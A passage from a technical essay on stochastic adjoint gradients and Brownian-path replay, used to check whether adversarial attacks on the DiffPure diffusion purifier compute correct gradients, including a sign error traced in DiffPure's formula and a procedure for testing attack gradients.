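The same calculation can be done for the Stratonovich equation $dx = x\circ dw$ with Heun's method, which takes a provisional step and then averages the coefficients at its two ends. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1+\Delta w+\tfrac12(\Delta w)^2$ going forward and by $1-\Delta w+\tfrac12(\Delta w)^2$ going backward. The product of these two factors is $1+\tfrac14(\Delta w)^4$, and the product over all steps does tend to 1. This is because the average of the two endpoints is the same in both directions, whereas the start of a step becomes its end when time is reversed.

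Li and colleagues rely on a theorem by the probabilist Hiroshi Kunita that generalizes this. If the coefficients are smooth enough, then for almost every noise path the map from starting state to final state is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and the inverse solves the same Stratonovich equation with $b$ and $\sigma$ negated.

An Itô equation therefore has to be converted to Stratonovich form first. In one dimension, this means subtracting $\tfrac12\sigma\,\partial\sigma/\partial x$ from the drift, so that $dx = x\,dw$ becomes $dx = -\tfrac12 x\,dt + x\circ dw$. Kidger, Foster and colleagues (*Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs*, 2021) prefer to start from Stratonovich equations, because the gradient pass would otherwise have to differentiate the correction term, which already contains a derivative.

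None of this troubles someone who differentiates the solver's own steps. Leburu, Nurbekyan and Ruthotto (2026), in *Differentiating through Stochastic Differential Equations*, show that this is reliable for both kinds of integral. For Euler–Maruyama, numbering the steps upwards from 0, the chain rule gives

$$a_n = \Big(I + h\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial x} + \Delta w_n\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a_{n+1},$$

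with both Jacobians at $x_n$. The danger comes with turning this recursion into a differential equation and then discretising it again. The increment $\Delta w_n$ multiplies the gradient at the later end of the step. Suppose a programmer reads the recursion as an ordinary Itô equation and puts the gradient at the earlier end. For $dx = x\,dw$ each step of the gradient pass then divides by $1-\Delta w$ when it should multiply by $1+\Delta w$, and over the whole path the gradient comes out too large by a factor of $e^{T}$. Again, no step size is small enough to repair it.

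### The backward system and its convergence theorem

For a Stratonovich equation with one source of noise, Li and colleagues obtain the state and the gradient at any earlier time $s$ from their values at $T$:

$$x(s) = x(T) - \int_s^T b\,dr - \int_s^T \sigma\circ dw,$$

$$a(s) = a(T) + \int_s^T \Big(\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a\,dr + \int_s^T \Big(\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a\circ dw .$$

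With more sources of noise, each adds a term of the same form. A solver needs only vector-Jacobian products, as in the deterministic case. Kidger and colleagues write the gradient's equation in differential form, with a minus sign in front of both terms:

$$da = -\Big(\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a\,dt - \Big(\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a\circ dw .$$

It is the adjoint equation with a noise term added.

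The theory of stochastic integrals assumes that a solution never depends on noise it has not yet reached. Solving backward from $x(T)$ violates this assumption, because $x(T)$ depends on the whole noise path. Li and colleagues first prove the result for an endpoint fixed in advance, which gives a function $\mathsf F$ that takes an endpoint and a noise path and returns a gradient. They then insert the endpoint that the original equation reached. If $\mathsf G$ maps the starting state and the noise path to that endpoint, the gradient is $\mathsf F(\mathsf G(x(0),w),w)$.

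A program replaces both functions by solvers with some step size $h$. Li and colleagues prove that the computed gradient converges in probability to the true one as $h$ shrinks, under two conditions:

1. From any fixed starting point, both solvers converge in probability to the exact solution.
2. The gradient solver's error also vanishes uniformly. For any bound $M$, the largest error over all endpoints of size up to $M$ tends to zero in probability.

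The gradient solver must converge uniformly over starting points because it starts from the other solver's output, which is random and changes with $h$. The proof splits the total error into the error from starting at a slightly wrong endpoint and the error the gradient solver adds from there. Convergence from each fixed point separately would not bound the second error.

Common solvers are known to meet condition 1. As far as Li and colleagues knew, nobody working on numerical methods for stochastic equations had considered condition 2. They prove that Euler–Maruyama meets it in one dimension. Extending their proof to $d$ dimensions requires a bound on the $p$-th moments of the solver's error for some $p$ greater than $d$, so for a CIFAR-10 image $p$ must exceed 3,072. They call condition 2 strong but think it is reasonable to expect for smooth equations. The theorem also assumes that $b$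 and $\sigma$ have bounded derivatives of every order in the state, which excludes networks with ReLU activations, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

A larger problem for a tester is that the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The error vanishes as the step size shrinks, but the theorem doesn't bound it at $h=0.001$. Li and colleagues listed the rates for general solvers as unknown in 2020, and later results fill the gap only in part. Foster and Jelinčič (2023), in *On the Convergence of Adaptive Approximations for Stochastic Differential Equations*, proved that Heun's method and a simplified version of Milstein's converge along almost every noise path, even when the choice of step size depends on future noise. Euler–Maruyama can converge to a wrong answer in that case. But their theorem covers only the states, not the gradient, and it also gives no rate. Kidger and colleagues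 avoided the question by using a solver whose steps a program can undo exactly.

### Replaying the same noise

The simplest way to reproduce the noise is to store it, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. They also wanted a method whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps and which works when the gradient pass uses different time points from the original pass. A stored list of increments does not directly give the noise at times between its entries.

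Their virtual Brownian tree computes the noise path on demand from a single random seed. It uses the Brownian bridge, a formula for the distribution of Brownian motion between two times at which its values are known. Let an interval have length $\ell$, and let the noise path have the values $w_{\text{left}}$ and $w_{\text{right}}$ at its two ends. A fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the interval, each coordinate is normal, with

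$$\text{mean } w_{\text{left}}+\lambda\,(w_{\text{right}}-w_{\text{left}}),\qquad \text{variance } \lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ell .$$

At the midpoint, the mean is the average of the two end values and the variance is a quarter of the interval's length.

Suppose the noise path runs from time 0 to 0.1 and a solver needs its value at 0.03, with a tolerance of 0.0001. The algorithm draws the value at the midpoint, 0.05. Since 0.03 lies to the left, it continues with the interval from 0 to 0.05 and draws the value at 0.025. It then takes the right half of that interval and draws the value at 0.0375, and so on. The eighth midpoint, 0.03008, is within the tolerance, so the algorithm returns the value there.

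Each draw has its own seed, which the algorithm derives from the parent interval's seed with a splittable random number generator. The same sequence of left and right turns always gives the same seeds and therefore the same numbers, so the program can discard each value after using it. It only has to keep the first seed and the values at the two ends of the time range until the gradient pass.

The number of halvings per query grows with the logarithm of the required precision. Li and colleagues compare the methods for a solver with $L$ fixed steps and a total of $D$ state variables and parameters. They measure both memory and time in units of one evaluation of $b$ and $\sigma$.

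| Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the effect of every nudge alongside the solver | constant | proportional to $LD$ |
| Backpropagate through the solver | proportional to $L$ | proportional to $L$ |
| Stochastic adjoint with a virtual Brownian tree | constant | proportional to $L\log L$ |

The logarithm matters less for an image purifier than it appears to from the table. It counts rounds of random number generation, and generating eight rounds of 3,072 numbers takes far less computation than one call to a score network.

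The original tree's answers are also approximate. In the example, it returned the noise at time 0.03008 instead of 0.03. The replay still works, because querying the same time twice gives the same number, but the increments no longer have exactly the right distribution for the solver's steps. *Single-seed generation of Brownian paths and integrals* (2024) fixes this with a version of the tree that matches the distribution of Brownian motion exactly at all query times, provided they are at least the tolerance apart. It still needs only one seed. According to *Rex* (2025), it does this by interpolating between query points.

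The Brownian Interval of Kidger and colleagues is also exact, in this case because it does not round times to a fixed grid. It keeps a binary tree of time intervals, each with its own seed, starting from a single interval that covers the whole range. When a solver needs the noise increment over some step, the algorithm splits existing intervals so that the tree contains that step exactly. It then uses the bridge formula to compute the increment from the one over the enclosing interval.

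The algorithm caches recently computed increments, because working down from the top of the tree on every query would be slow. A solver usually queries a step next to the last one, so most queries take constant time. The cache has a fixed size and is stored in the graphics card's memory. The tree grows with the number of queries, but it is stored in the computer's ordinary memory and takes little space.

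Kidger and colleagues timed the virtual Brownian tree and the Brownian Interval over 100 subintervals, which is also the number of steps DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10. At a size of 2,560, solving a stochastic equation took 2.0 seconds with the tree and 1.3 seconds with the Interval. At a size of 32,768, it took 500 seconds with the tree and 47 with the Interval. When they timed access to the noise alone, the largest size took 2.9 seconds with the tree and 0.35 with the Interval. If anything, the comparison favoured the tree, which was optimised C++ code, whereas they had written the Interval in Python. By the time they published, the Interval was already the default in torchsde, the library that Nie and colleagues later used for DiffPure.

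### Noise that does not depend on the image

In a diffusion sampler the noise strength $g(t)$ changes with time but is the same for every image. All the trouble with stochastic integrals came from $\sigma$ changing with the state during a step, and here it doesn't. The derivative $\partial\sigma/\partial x$ is zero, so the Itô correction vanishes and the two integrals agree. (Euler–Maruyama is also safe with adaptive steps in this case, since the term that it lacks in Foster and Jelinčič's condition is zero.)

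The noise term in the gradient's equation contains the same derivative, so it vanishes too. Write the drift of DiffPure's sampler as $f_{\text{rev}}(x,t) = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,[x+2s_\theta(x,t)]$, as Nie and colleagues do. The backward system becomes

$$dx = f_{\text{rev}}(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,d\bar w,\qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a ,$$

with time running from 0 up to $t^*$ and $\bar w$ the noise path of the denoising pass. Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *AdjointDEIS*, make the same observation, that the gradient equations of a stochastic diffusion model reduce to an ordinary differential equation. They use it to build specialised solvers for the gradient, and for these they do give orders of convergence.

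It would be a mistake to conclude that the gradient pass can ignore the noise. The Jacobian $\partial f_{\text{rev}}/\partial x$ contains the Jacobian of the score network at $x(t)$, and $x(t)$ depends on every draw the sampler made. With Euler–Maruyama one step of the gradient pass reads

$$\hat x_k = \hat x_{k-1} + h f_{\text{rev}}(\hat x_{k-1},t_{k-1}) - \sqrt{h\beta_{k-1}}\;z_k,$$

$$\hat a_k = \hat a_{k-1} - h\Big(\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}}{\partial x}(\hat x_{k-1},t_{k-1})\Big)^{\!\top}\hat a_{k-1},$$

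where $z_k$ has to be the very draw that the sampler added between $x_k$ and $x_{k-1}$. The draws that DiffPure's sampler adds on CIFAR-10 have a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1095}\approx 0.33$ per pixel, slightly more than the noise of the initial noising step. If the gradient pass subtracts other draws, it evaluates the network's derivatives on images that the sampler never visited. The result is still a plausible-looking gradient, and nothing in the code will report an error.

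Even with the right noise draws, the solver's step does not exactly undo the sampler's step, because it computes both the drift and the size of the noise from the lower end of the interval. The deterministic case has the same problem, but only with the drift.

The attacker needs the noisy image at $t^*$ that actually led to this clean one. The original noising equation also runs from a clean image at time 0 to a noisy one at $t^*$, but it has a different drift, $-\tfrac12\beta x$, which does not involve the score. Running it would produce one of the many noisy images that could have led to this clean one.

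An attacker who averages gradients over 20 random runs therefore needs 20 seeds, and each gradient pass must use the seed of its own run. The attacker does not need to replay the draw $\varepsilon$ from the initial noising step, because $x(t^*)$ already contains its effect and the derivative of that step does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

### DiffPure's formula, line by line

Nie and colleagues state the system for their sampler in Proposition 3.3. They pass the pair consisting of the purified image and its gradient to a solver, which runs from time 0 to $t^*$ with the following drift, noise strength and noise path (writing $a$ for their $z$):

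$$\tilde f=\begin{pmatrix} f_{\text{rev}}(x,t)\\[2pt] \dfrac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}(x,t)}{\partial x}\,a\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde g=\begin{pmatrix}-g_{\text{rev}}(t)\,\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde w(t)=\begin{pmatrix}-w(1-t)\\-w(1-t)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper row of $\tilde f$ is the sampler's drift with its sign unchanged. This is correct because the denoising pass uses the drift with negative time steps and the gradient pass uses it with positive ones, so the steps already account for the sign change.

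The noise term has two minus signs. The noise path $w$ uses $1-t$ as its time variable, and the minus sign in $\tilde w$ corrects for this reversal, so that the increments of $\tilde w$ are the ones the sampler added. The minus sign in front of $g_{\text{rev}}$ then subtracts them. Every term in the state's equation is therefore correct.

In the gradient's row the noise strength is zero, as it should be, and the lower entry of $\tilde w$ has no effect.

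That leaves the lower row of $\tilde f$, with its missing minus sign. It should be $-(\partial f_{\text{rev}}/\partial x)^{\top}a$, and the derivation in their Appendix A.3 shows where the minus went. They begin by defining a drift for the clock that reads $1-t$:

$$f_{\text{fwd}}(x,t) = -f_{\text{rev}}(x,1-t).$$

They then apply the algorithm of Li and colleagues, which gives a drift of $-f_{\text{fwd}}(x,-t)$ for the state and $+\dfrac{\partial f_{\text{fwd}}(x,-t)}{\partial x}\,a$ for the gradient. Both are correct. By the definition, $f_{\text{fwd}}(x,-t)$ equals $-f_{\text{rev}}(x,1+t)$. Substituting this should turn the state's drift into $+f_{\text{rev}}(x,1+t)$ and the gradient's into

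$$-\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}(x,1+t)}{\partial x}\,a .$$

The appendix changes the sign for the state but not for the gradient. It finally shifts the time variable by one, which gives the proposition as printed.

Blasingame and Liu offer an independent check on the sign. They use the same direction of time, with the clean image at time 0, and their gradient equation for the deterministic sampler has the minus sign.

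The printed formula also lacks the transpose on the Jacobian. This would make no difference with a perfect score, which is the gradient of $\log p_t$ and so has a symmetric matrix of second derivatives as its Jacobian, but a trained network's Jacobian need not be symmetric. A vector-Jacobian product applies the transpose automatically. Implementing the printed formula literally, with a Jacobian-vector product, would give a slightly different gradient even after correcting the sign.

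The slip need not have affected DiffPure's published results. Nie and colleagues used torchsde's adjoint routine, which constructs the gradient equation from the sampler's drift and noise strength, so they did not have to enter the proposition's formula themselves. Their test on an example with a known answer also suggests that the code was correct, because the gradient error shrank steadily as they reduced the step size. With the wrong sign, the error would have levelled off at a large value.

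### The Gaussian example with noise

That test uses the one-dimensional Gaussian data from the deterministic case. With the same variance $\sigma(t)^2 = 1-(1-\sigma_0^2)\alpha(t)$ and score $-x/\sigma(t)^2$, the stochastic sampler's drift is

$$f_{\text{rev}}(x,t) = \beta(t)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma(t)^2}-\frac12\Big)x .$$

The gradient equation is then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\beta(t)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma(t)^2}-\frac12\Big)a .$$

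To solve it, note that $d\sigma^2/dt = \beta(1-\sigma^2)$, which makes $\beta/\sigma^2$ the derivative of $\ln\big[\sigma^2/(1-\sigma^2)\big]$. The integral of $\tfrac12\beta$ up to $t^*$ is $-\tfrac12\ln\alpha(t^*)$. Putting these together, and writing $\alpha$ for $\alpha(t^*)$,

$$\frac{a(t^*)}{a(0)} = \frac{\sigma_0^2\sqrt{\alpha}}{1-\alpha+\sigma_0^2\,\alpha}.$$

Nie and colleagues reach the same expression without an adjoint equation. They find the distribution of the clean value given the noisy one, which is again normal, and differentiate its mean with respect to the noisy value. Since the sampler's noise does not depend on its input, the derivative of the mean is also the derivative of the output.

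With $\alpha\approx 0.896$, the formula gives the values in the third column below. The last column gives the values with the printed plus sign, which are the reciprocals of those in the third column because flipping the sign turns decay into growth at the same rate.

| Variance of clean data, $\sigma_0^2$ | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler | Stochastic sampler, printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
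| 0.1 | 0.719 | 0.490 | 2.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.298 | 0.084 | 11.9 |

A tester can again tell from the result which sign a program uses. For the two-pixel image from the deterministic case, the correct gradient at the original image is now about $(0.62,\ 0.30)$. The printed sign gives about $(24,\ -21)$, which would move the second pixel in the wrong direction.

The stochastic sampler also passes on less of a perturbation than the deterministic one does. When $\sigma_0^2=0.1$, an attacker who uses the full budget of 0.063 moves the purified value by 0.029 with the stochastic sampler and by 0.043 with the deterministic one. When $\sigma_0^2=0.01$, the figures are 0.005 and 0.018. Both samplers produce outputs with the same variance, but the stochastic one draws part of that variance from fresh noise, so its output depends less on its input. At least some of the 31-point gap between DiffPure's two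 versions could therefore be real, as Nie and colleagues supposed, and would remain if the attacker had perfect gradients. Real images are far from Gaussian, though, so we cannot use this example to estimate how much.

The example cannot test whether code replays the noise correctly, because its drift is linear in $x$ and the Jacobian is therefore the same at every state. A gradient pass that used the wrong seed, or no noise at all, would still return 0.490. The steadily shrinking error that Nie and colleagues report is therefore evidence that their signs and time steps are right, but not that their program replayed the noise correctly. Testing the replay requires a score whose slope varies with the state, such as the score of a mixture of two normal distributions, which still has an exact formula.

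## Checking how accurate the computed gradient is

A gradient pass can use the right signs and replay the right noise but still return a different gradient from ordinary backpropagation. Whether the difference is an error depends on which function the tester wants to differentiate.

### Two gradients for one sampler

The solver gradient is the exact derivative of the sequence of steps that the program executes. The continuous gradient is the derivative of the differential equation's exact solution, which those steps approximate. Ordinary backpropagation computes the solver gradient, up to rounding. The adjoint method approximately solves the equation for the continuous gradient, so in general it returns neither gradient exactly.

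A single Euler step shows the difference. Take $dx/dt=-x^3$, start from $x=1$ and use a step of $h=0.1$. (Time runs upwards here, to keep the signs simple.) The program computes $1-0.1\times 1^3=0.9$. There are three candidates for the derivative of this endpoint with respect to the start:

- **Solver gradient.** The program's formula is $x-hx^3$, and its derivative at $x=1$ is $1-3h=0.700$.
- **Adjoint step.** The gradient pass starts from the end state, 0.9, and evaluates the slope there. It gets $1-3h\,(0.9)^2=0.757$.
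- **Continuous gradient.** The equation's exact solution is $x/\sqrt{1+2x^2t}$. Its derivative at $x=1$ and $t=0.1$ is $1.2^{-3/2}=0.761$.

The adjoint gradient closely matches the gradient of the exact solution, but it is 8% larger than the solver gradient. If the starting value rises by 0.01, the program's output rises by 0.0070, whereas the adjoint gradient gives a rise of 0.0076. An attacker needs the solver gradient because the classifier receives the program's output.

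An error of 8% does not change a gradient's sign by itself, but the error from a larger step can. With $h=0.4$ the program overshoots, and its slope at $x=1$ is $1-1.2=-0.2$, so a higher start gives a lower end. The adjoint step gives 0.568 and the continuous gradient is 0.414, both positive, so an attacker who used either would move the pixel the wrong way. Small errors can also flip the sign when the gradient is a sum of parts that nearly cancel. Suppose a pixel affects the loss through the first example's step and also by a second route with derivative −0.73. The total is −0.030 with the solver gradient and +0.027 with the adjoint. In a sampler each pixel influences many others through the score network, so every entry of the gradient is a sum of this kind.

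In other fields the continuous gradient may be the right one. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a report on differentiable physics simulation, recommends it when the continuous problem is the real target, or when the discretisation changes with the design. An engineer who optimises a part by simulation cares about the physical part and uses the solver only to predict how it will behave. A tester cares about the solver's steps themselves, because they are the defence.

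The gap between the two gradients shrinks with the step size. With two steps of 0.05 instead of one step of 0.1, the solver gradient is 0.735 and the adjoint gradient is 0.759. *ANODE* (Gholami, Keutzer and Biros, 2019) describes the mismatch for a single Euler step as backpropagating through a network after replacing its input with its output. It finds that the error is proportional to the step size except in rare cases. It also warns of inconsistent gradients "for small time step sizes", a phrase that *Same Physics, Different Gradients* repeats, but its own scaling implies that large steps cause the inconsistency. *Zero-Shot Size Transfer for Neural ODEs on Sparse Random Graphs* (2026) writes out both gradients for Euler's method on the same time grid and notes that the adjoint's result depends on the grid.

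### Why retracing the path magnifies errors

In the one-step example, the gradient pass used the correct end state. Over many steps, it has to use states that it has recovered itself, and the reconstruction error is the gap between these and the states the sampler visited. Even in the example, the recovered start is $0.9+0.1\times 0.9^3=0.973$ instead of 1. Retracing works in exact arithmetic, but *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* points out that a numerical solver may not compute gradients accurately even when they are well defined.

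Purifiers are a hard case. They turn different noisy versions of a picture into similar clean ones, so differences between states tend to shrink during the denoising pass. On the way back, the same differences grow, and so do the solver's errors. The simplest contracting equation is $dx/dt=-\lambda x$. An Euler step multiplies $x$ by $1-h\lambda$, and a step back multiplies it by $1+h\lambda$. After $N$ steps in each direction, the pass returns

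$$\big(1-h^2\lambda^2\big)^N$$

times the true start. For $h\lambda=0.5$ and $N=10$ this is about 0.056, so a path that began at 1 appears to have begun near zero. Smaller steps help, but slowly. With 100 steps over the same time span the pass returns 0.78 of the start, and with 1,000 steps it returns 0.975.

In a harder example, with $\lambda=100$ over one unit of time, Gholami and colleagues say that getting both directions right to 1% takes about 200,000 steps. (For a round trip with Euler's method, the formula above gives a figure closer to a million.) They say that for $\lambda=10{,}000$ no number of steps is enough in double precision (64 bits, or about 16 significant digits).

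Adaptive step sizes do not solve the problem. Gholami and colleagues sent an image through a single block with a random 3 × 3 convolution, then tried to recover it by solving backwards with an adaptive Runge–Kutta method. The result looked nothing like the original under any of the four activation settings they used. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, saw similar mismatches with MATLAB's standard adaptive solver, both for a random convolution and for the van der Pol equation, a textbook oscillator. Random convolutions only roughly resemble a trained score network, so these examples show only that such failures are possible.

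Zhuang and colleagues also derive a formula for the round-trip error and conclude from it that the leading errors cannot cancel unless the equation leaves its input unchanged. This conclusion is too strong, because the leading errors do cancel when Heun's method is applied to the decay equation. The method multiplies $x$ by $1-h\lambda+\tfrac12h^2\lambda^2$ on the way out and by $1+h\lambda+\tfrac12h^2\lambda^2$ on the way back, and the product is $1+\tfrac14h^4\lambda^4$. Ten steps with $h\lambda=0.5$ return 1.17 times the starting value, where Euler's method returned 0.056. Their practical point still holds, since a general-purpose solver run forward and then backward does not return exactly to its starting value.

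The one-dimensional Gaussian example gives an estimate of how strongly DiffPure's sampler contracts. It showed the factor by which a small change at $t^*$ shrinks by time 0. An error at time 0 grows by the reciprocal of that factor when the gradient pass runs back to $t^*$.

| Standard deviation of clean data | Growth of an error, deterministic sampler | Growth of an error, stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|
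| 0.32 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 1,100 |

On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 is only slightly more than the step between adjacent levels of the 256 brightness levels. Photographs probably vary this little in some directions, such as fine checkerboard patterns, because neighbouring pixels are alike. An error of 0.001 in such a direction near time 0 would grow to about 1 by $t^*$.

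Most of that growth happens close to time 0. For a standard deviation of 0.01, $h\lambda$ is about 0.33, 0.41 and 0.57 in the stochastic sampler's last three steps, compared with 0.02 at $t^*$. The decay example's value of 0.5 is therefore realistic for the end of a denoising pass.

The table shows that errors grow much faster when the gradient pass retraces the stochastic sampler. This makes it more plausible that a weaker attack caused part of the 31-point gap between DiffPure's deterministic and stochastic versions. The size of that part cannot be estimated from the table, because reconstruction error in a linear model does not cause gradient error. In the decay equation, the adjoint multiplies the gradient by $1-h\lambda$ at every step, whatever state it has recovered. After ten steps it returns $0.5^{10}$, which is exactly the solver gradient, even though the recovered start is 94% too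 small. Reconstruction error affects the gradient only if the Jacobian changes with the state, as it does in a neural network.

### What the accuracy studies measured

Studies of the adjoint's accuracy have compared it with different references, and the choice of reference affects which method appears more accurate. Li and colleagues used the continuous gradient. For three stochastic equations with closed-form solutions, they solved the backward system with the Milstein scheme and compared the result with the exact derivative. On the problem in the main text, the error over 64 noise paths fell as the step size decreased. On all three problems, it tended to fall when they gave an adaptive solver a stricter tolerance. Backpropagating through Euler steps gave a larger error than the Milstein method did. The continuous gradient is a fair reference if the goal is to fit a continuous model, but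 DiffPure is a program that takes Euler steps, and backpropagating through those steps gives its exact gradient.

Kidger and colleagues made the comparison a tester needs by differentiating a small neural stochastic differential equation twice, once with the adjoint method and once by direct backpropagation through the same solver. The state had 32 dimensions, and the networks had one hidden layer of eight units. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients, divided by the larger of the two gradients' sums of absolute values.

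| Solver | Step 1 | Step 1/16 | Step 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 9.4% | 0.26% | 0.0048% |
| Heun | 14% | 1.4% | 0.028% |
| Reversible Heun | rounding error only | rounding error only | rounding error only |

They designed the reversible Heun method, whose steps a program can undo exactly. For the other two solvers, the error eventually falls roughly in proportion to the step size.

The table does not establish that DiffPure's gradient error is only a few hundredths of a percent, even though its step of 0.001 is almost the same as the one in the last column. DiffPure uses Euler–Maruyama, which Kidger and colleagues did not include in this test, and its score network is vastly larger than theirs. The effect of a given step size depends on $h\lambda$, and $\lambda$ can be very large for a network that has learned to remove fine noise.

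Most of the other evidence is indirect and comes from training neural ODEs on CIFAR-10. Gholami and colleagues replaced blocks of two image classifiers with ODE blocks and trained them with both kinds of gradient. Training with the adjoint gradient reached lower accuracy with Euler's method and diverged within the first epoch with an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver. Zhuang and colleagues report a test error of 9.8% for a network trained with the adjoint method and 4.85% for the same network trained with their method, which stores the states.

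The experiment is good evidence for the method Zhuang and colleagues propose, but those five points are poor evidence of how much damage reconstruction error does. Zhuang and colleagues also trained the network by direct backpropagation through the adaptive solver. This has no reconstruction error, yet the network's test error was 9.3%. They attribute this to the solver's search for a step size, which adds long chains of extra operations to the computation. The methods also used different solvers in training, a low-order one for their own method and a fifth-order one for the other two.

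Their three-body experiment isolates the effect better. They trained a neural ODE to predict the motion of three planets, and its mean squared error was 3.47 with the adjoint method, 0.21 with direct backpropagation and 0.16 with stored states. Three-body motion is chaotic, so small errors in a recovered path grow quickly.

*Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Onken and Ruthotto, 2020) mainly compares how much computation the two approaches need. Discretize-optimize differentiates the solver's steps, while optimize-discretize derives a continuous gradient equation and then solves it. Differentiating the steps took less computation on six of seven problems and cut training time by 39% to 97%, in one case from nine days to less than one. DiffPure takes a fixed number of steps in each pass, so it would not necessarily save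 as much.

Later work mostly assumes that the adjoint gradient is inaccurate. *A memory-efficient neural ODE framework based on high-level adjoint differentiation* (2022) calls it "not reverse-accurate" and differentiates the solver's steps instead. *Mixed Precision Training of Neural ODEs* (2025) leaves out the adjoint method because it needs an accurate solution in both directions, which the paper doubts a solver can provide when the network computes in low precision. *Greed is Good* (2025), which covers guided image generation, suggests solving the gradient equation on stored states and warns that exactly reversible solvers tend to be unstable.

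*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) cites theory showing that, under the usual smoothness and stability conditions, the gradient error shrinks at the same rate as the solver's error. So the adjoint method does not fail in principle. But the constants in such bounds depend on how fast the equation's right-hand side can change with the state, and with a score network it can change very fast near time 0.

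None of these studies attacked a purifier. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier to DiffPure, describes the adjoint gradient as approximate and says that later work found the original attack on DiffPure to be flawed. Lee and Kim cite the findings of Zhuang and colleagues as a reason to distrust the adjoint gradient, and their own attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy.

### DiffPure's own checks

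Nie and colleagues tested their gradient in two ways. They first ran the one-dimensional Gaussian test with five variances from 0.01 to 1. As the step size decreased, the relative difference between the adjoint gradient and the gradient from the exact formula shrank at the same rate for every variance.

The formula gives the continuous gradient, so the test does not measure how far the adjoint gradient is from the solver gradient. In this example the two happen to be close. The contraction rate at time $t$ is $\lambda(t)=\beta(t)\big(1/\sigma(t)^2-\tfrac12\big)$. The solver gradient is the product of $1-h\lambda(t_k)$ over the upper ends of the 100 intervals, and the adjoint gradient is the same product over the lower ends. The upper end of one interval is the lower end of the next, so the two products share 99 of their 100 factors. With $h=0.001$, the two products differ by 0.9% for a variance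 of 0.1 and by 0.8% for a variance of 0.01.

Neither product contains the states, so the test cannot detect reconstruction error or wrongly replayed noise. It also covers only mild contraction, since its smallest variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. On a photograph, retracing is hardest in the directions that vary least.

For the second check, Nie and colleagues used the real network. They cut the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 and found that robust accuracy "barely" changed. This is better evidence in one respect, because if numerical error had been weakening the attack, a tenfold smaller step should have reduced the error and lowered robust accuracy.

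This check is weak because the accuracy under attack could stay the same at both step sizes for several reasons. The gradient may have been accurate at both, or too poor at both to help the attack. A mistake that does not depend on the step size, such as replaying the wrong noise, would also leave the accuracy unchanged. Something else, such as the number of iterations, may also have limited the attack. The smaller step also changes the defence, because a sampler with 1,000 steps is a different program with its own solver gradient. Nie and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and report neither the two accuracies nor the number of images. With 100 steps, purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds on a V100 graphics card, so 1,000 steps would take well over a minute and a half. An attack needs many such runs, so a large sample is unlikely.

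Comparing the adjoint gradient directly with the solver gradient on the real score network would have been more informative than either check, and would have required only a few images.

### A procedure for testing a gradient

Before turning to the real network, a tester can run the code on a mixture of two normal distributions. With equal weights, means $\pm m$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, its score is

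$$\frac{1}{\sigma(t)^2}\left[-x+\mu\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mu x}{\sigma(t)^2}\Big)\right],\qquad \mu=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,m,$$

with the same $\sigma(t)^2$ as before. For $m=0.5$ and $\sigma_0^2=0.01$, its slope at $t^*=0.1$ is about +8.8 halfway between the two means and −7.6 at either noised mean. A gradient pass that retraces the wrong path will pick up the wrong slopes, and its answer will differ visibly from direct backpropagation.

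The test on the real purifier then has five steps:

1. **Fix the noise and use double precision.** Store the initial draw $\varepsilon$ and all the sampler's draws, and reuse them in every comparison. Switch off any other source of randomness, such as dropout. Otherwise a difference between two gradients may only reflect two different runs.

2. **Compare with direct backpropagation on a short run.** Ten steps of the real size usually fit in memory. Run them once from $t=0.01$ down to 0, where contraction is strongest, and once from 0.1 down to 0.09. The second run ends in a noisy image that the classifier cannot label, so use a fixed weighted sum of the pixels as the loss. Then repeat both runs with smaller steps over the same time spans, always comparing two gradients of the same program. The gap should shrink roughly in proportion to the step, as it did for Kidger and colleagues. If it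 levels off, the code probably has a bug.

3. **Check the full-length run with finite differences.** Choose a direction $v$ and a small distance $\eta$, run the whole defence twice with the same noise, and compare
$$\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\quad\text{with}\quad g^{\top}v,$$
where $g$ is the computed gradient. The left side approximates the solver gradient's slope in that direction, because it runs the actual program, and it stores no activations. With a loss near 1 and $\eta=10^{-5}$, rounding the two losses to single precision could shift the estimate by as much as 0.006. In double precision the shift is around $10^{-11}$. Try several values of $\eta$ and look for a range in which the answer stays constant, since a network with ReLU activations has kinks that can distort a single estimate.

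4. **Measure agreement in the terms that matter to the attack.** Cosine similarity, the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 when they point the same way. Sign agreement is the share of pixels on which they have the same sign, and for unrelated gradients it is about 50%. The two can disagree. In the two-pixel example for the deterministic sampler, the identity form of BPDA had a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with the true gradient but got one of the two signs wrong. That pixel mattered little to the loss, so it is worth weighting each sign by the size of the true gradient's entry. Measure agreement for single runs and for the EOT average, because averaging reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones.

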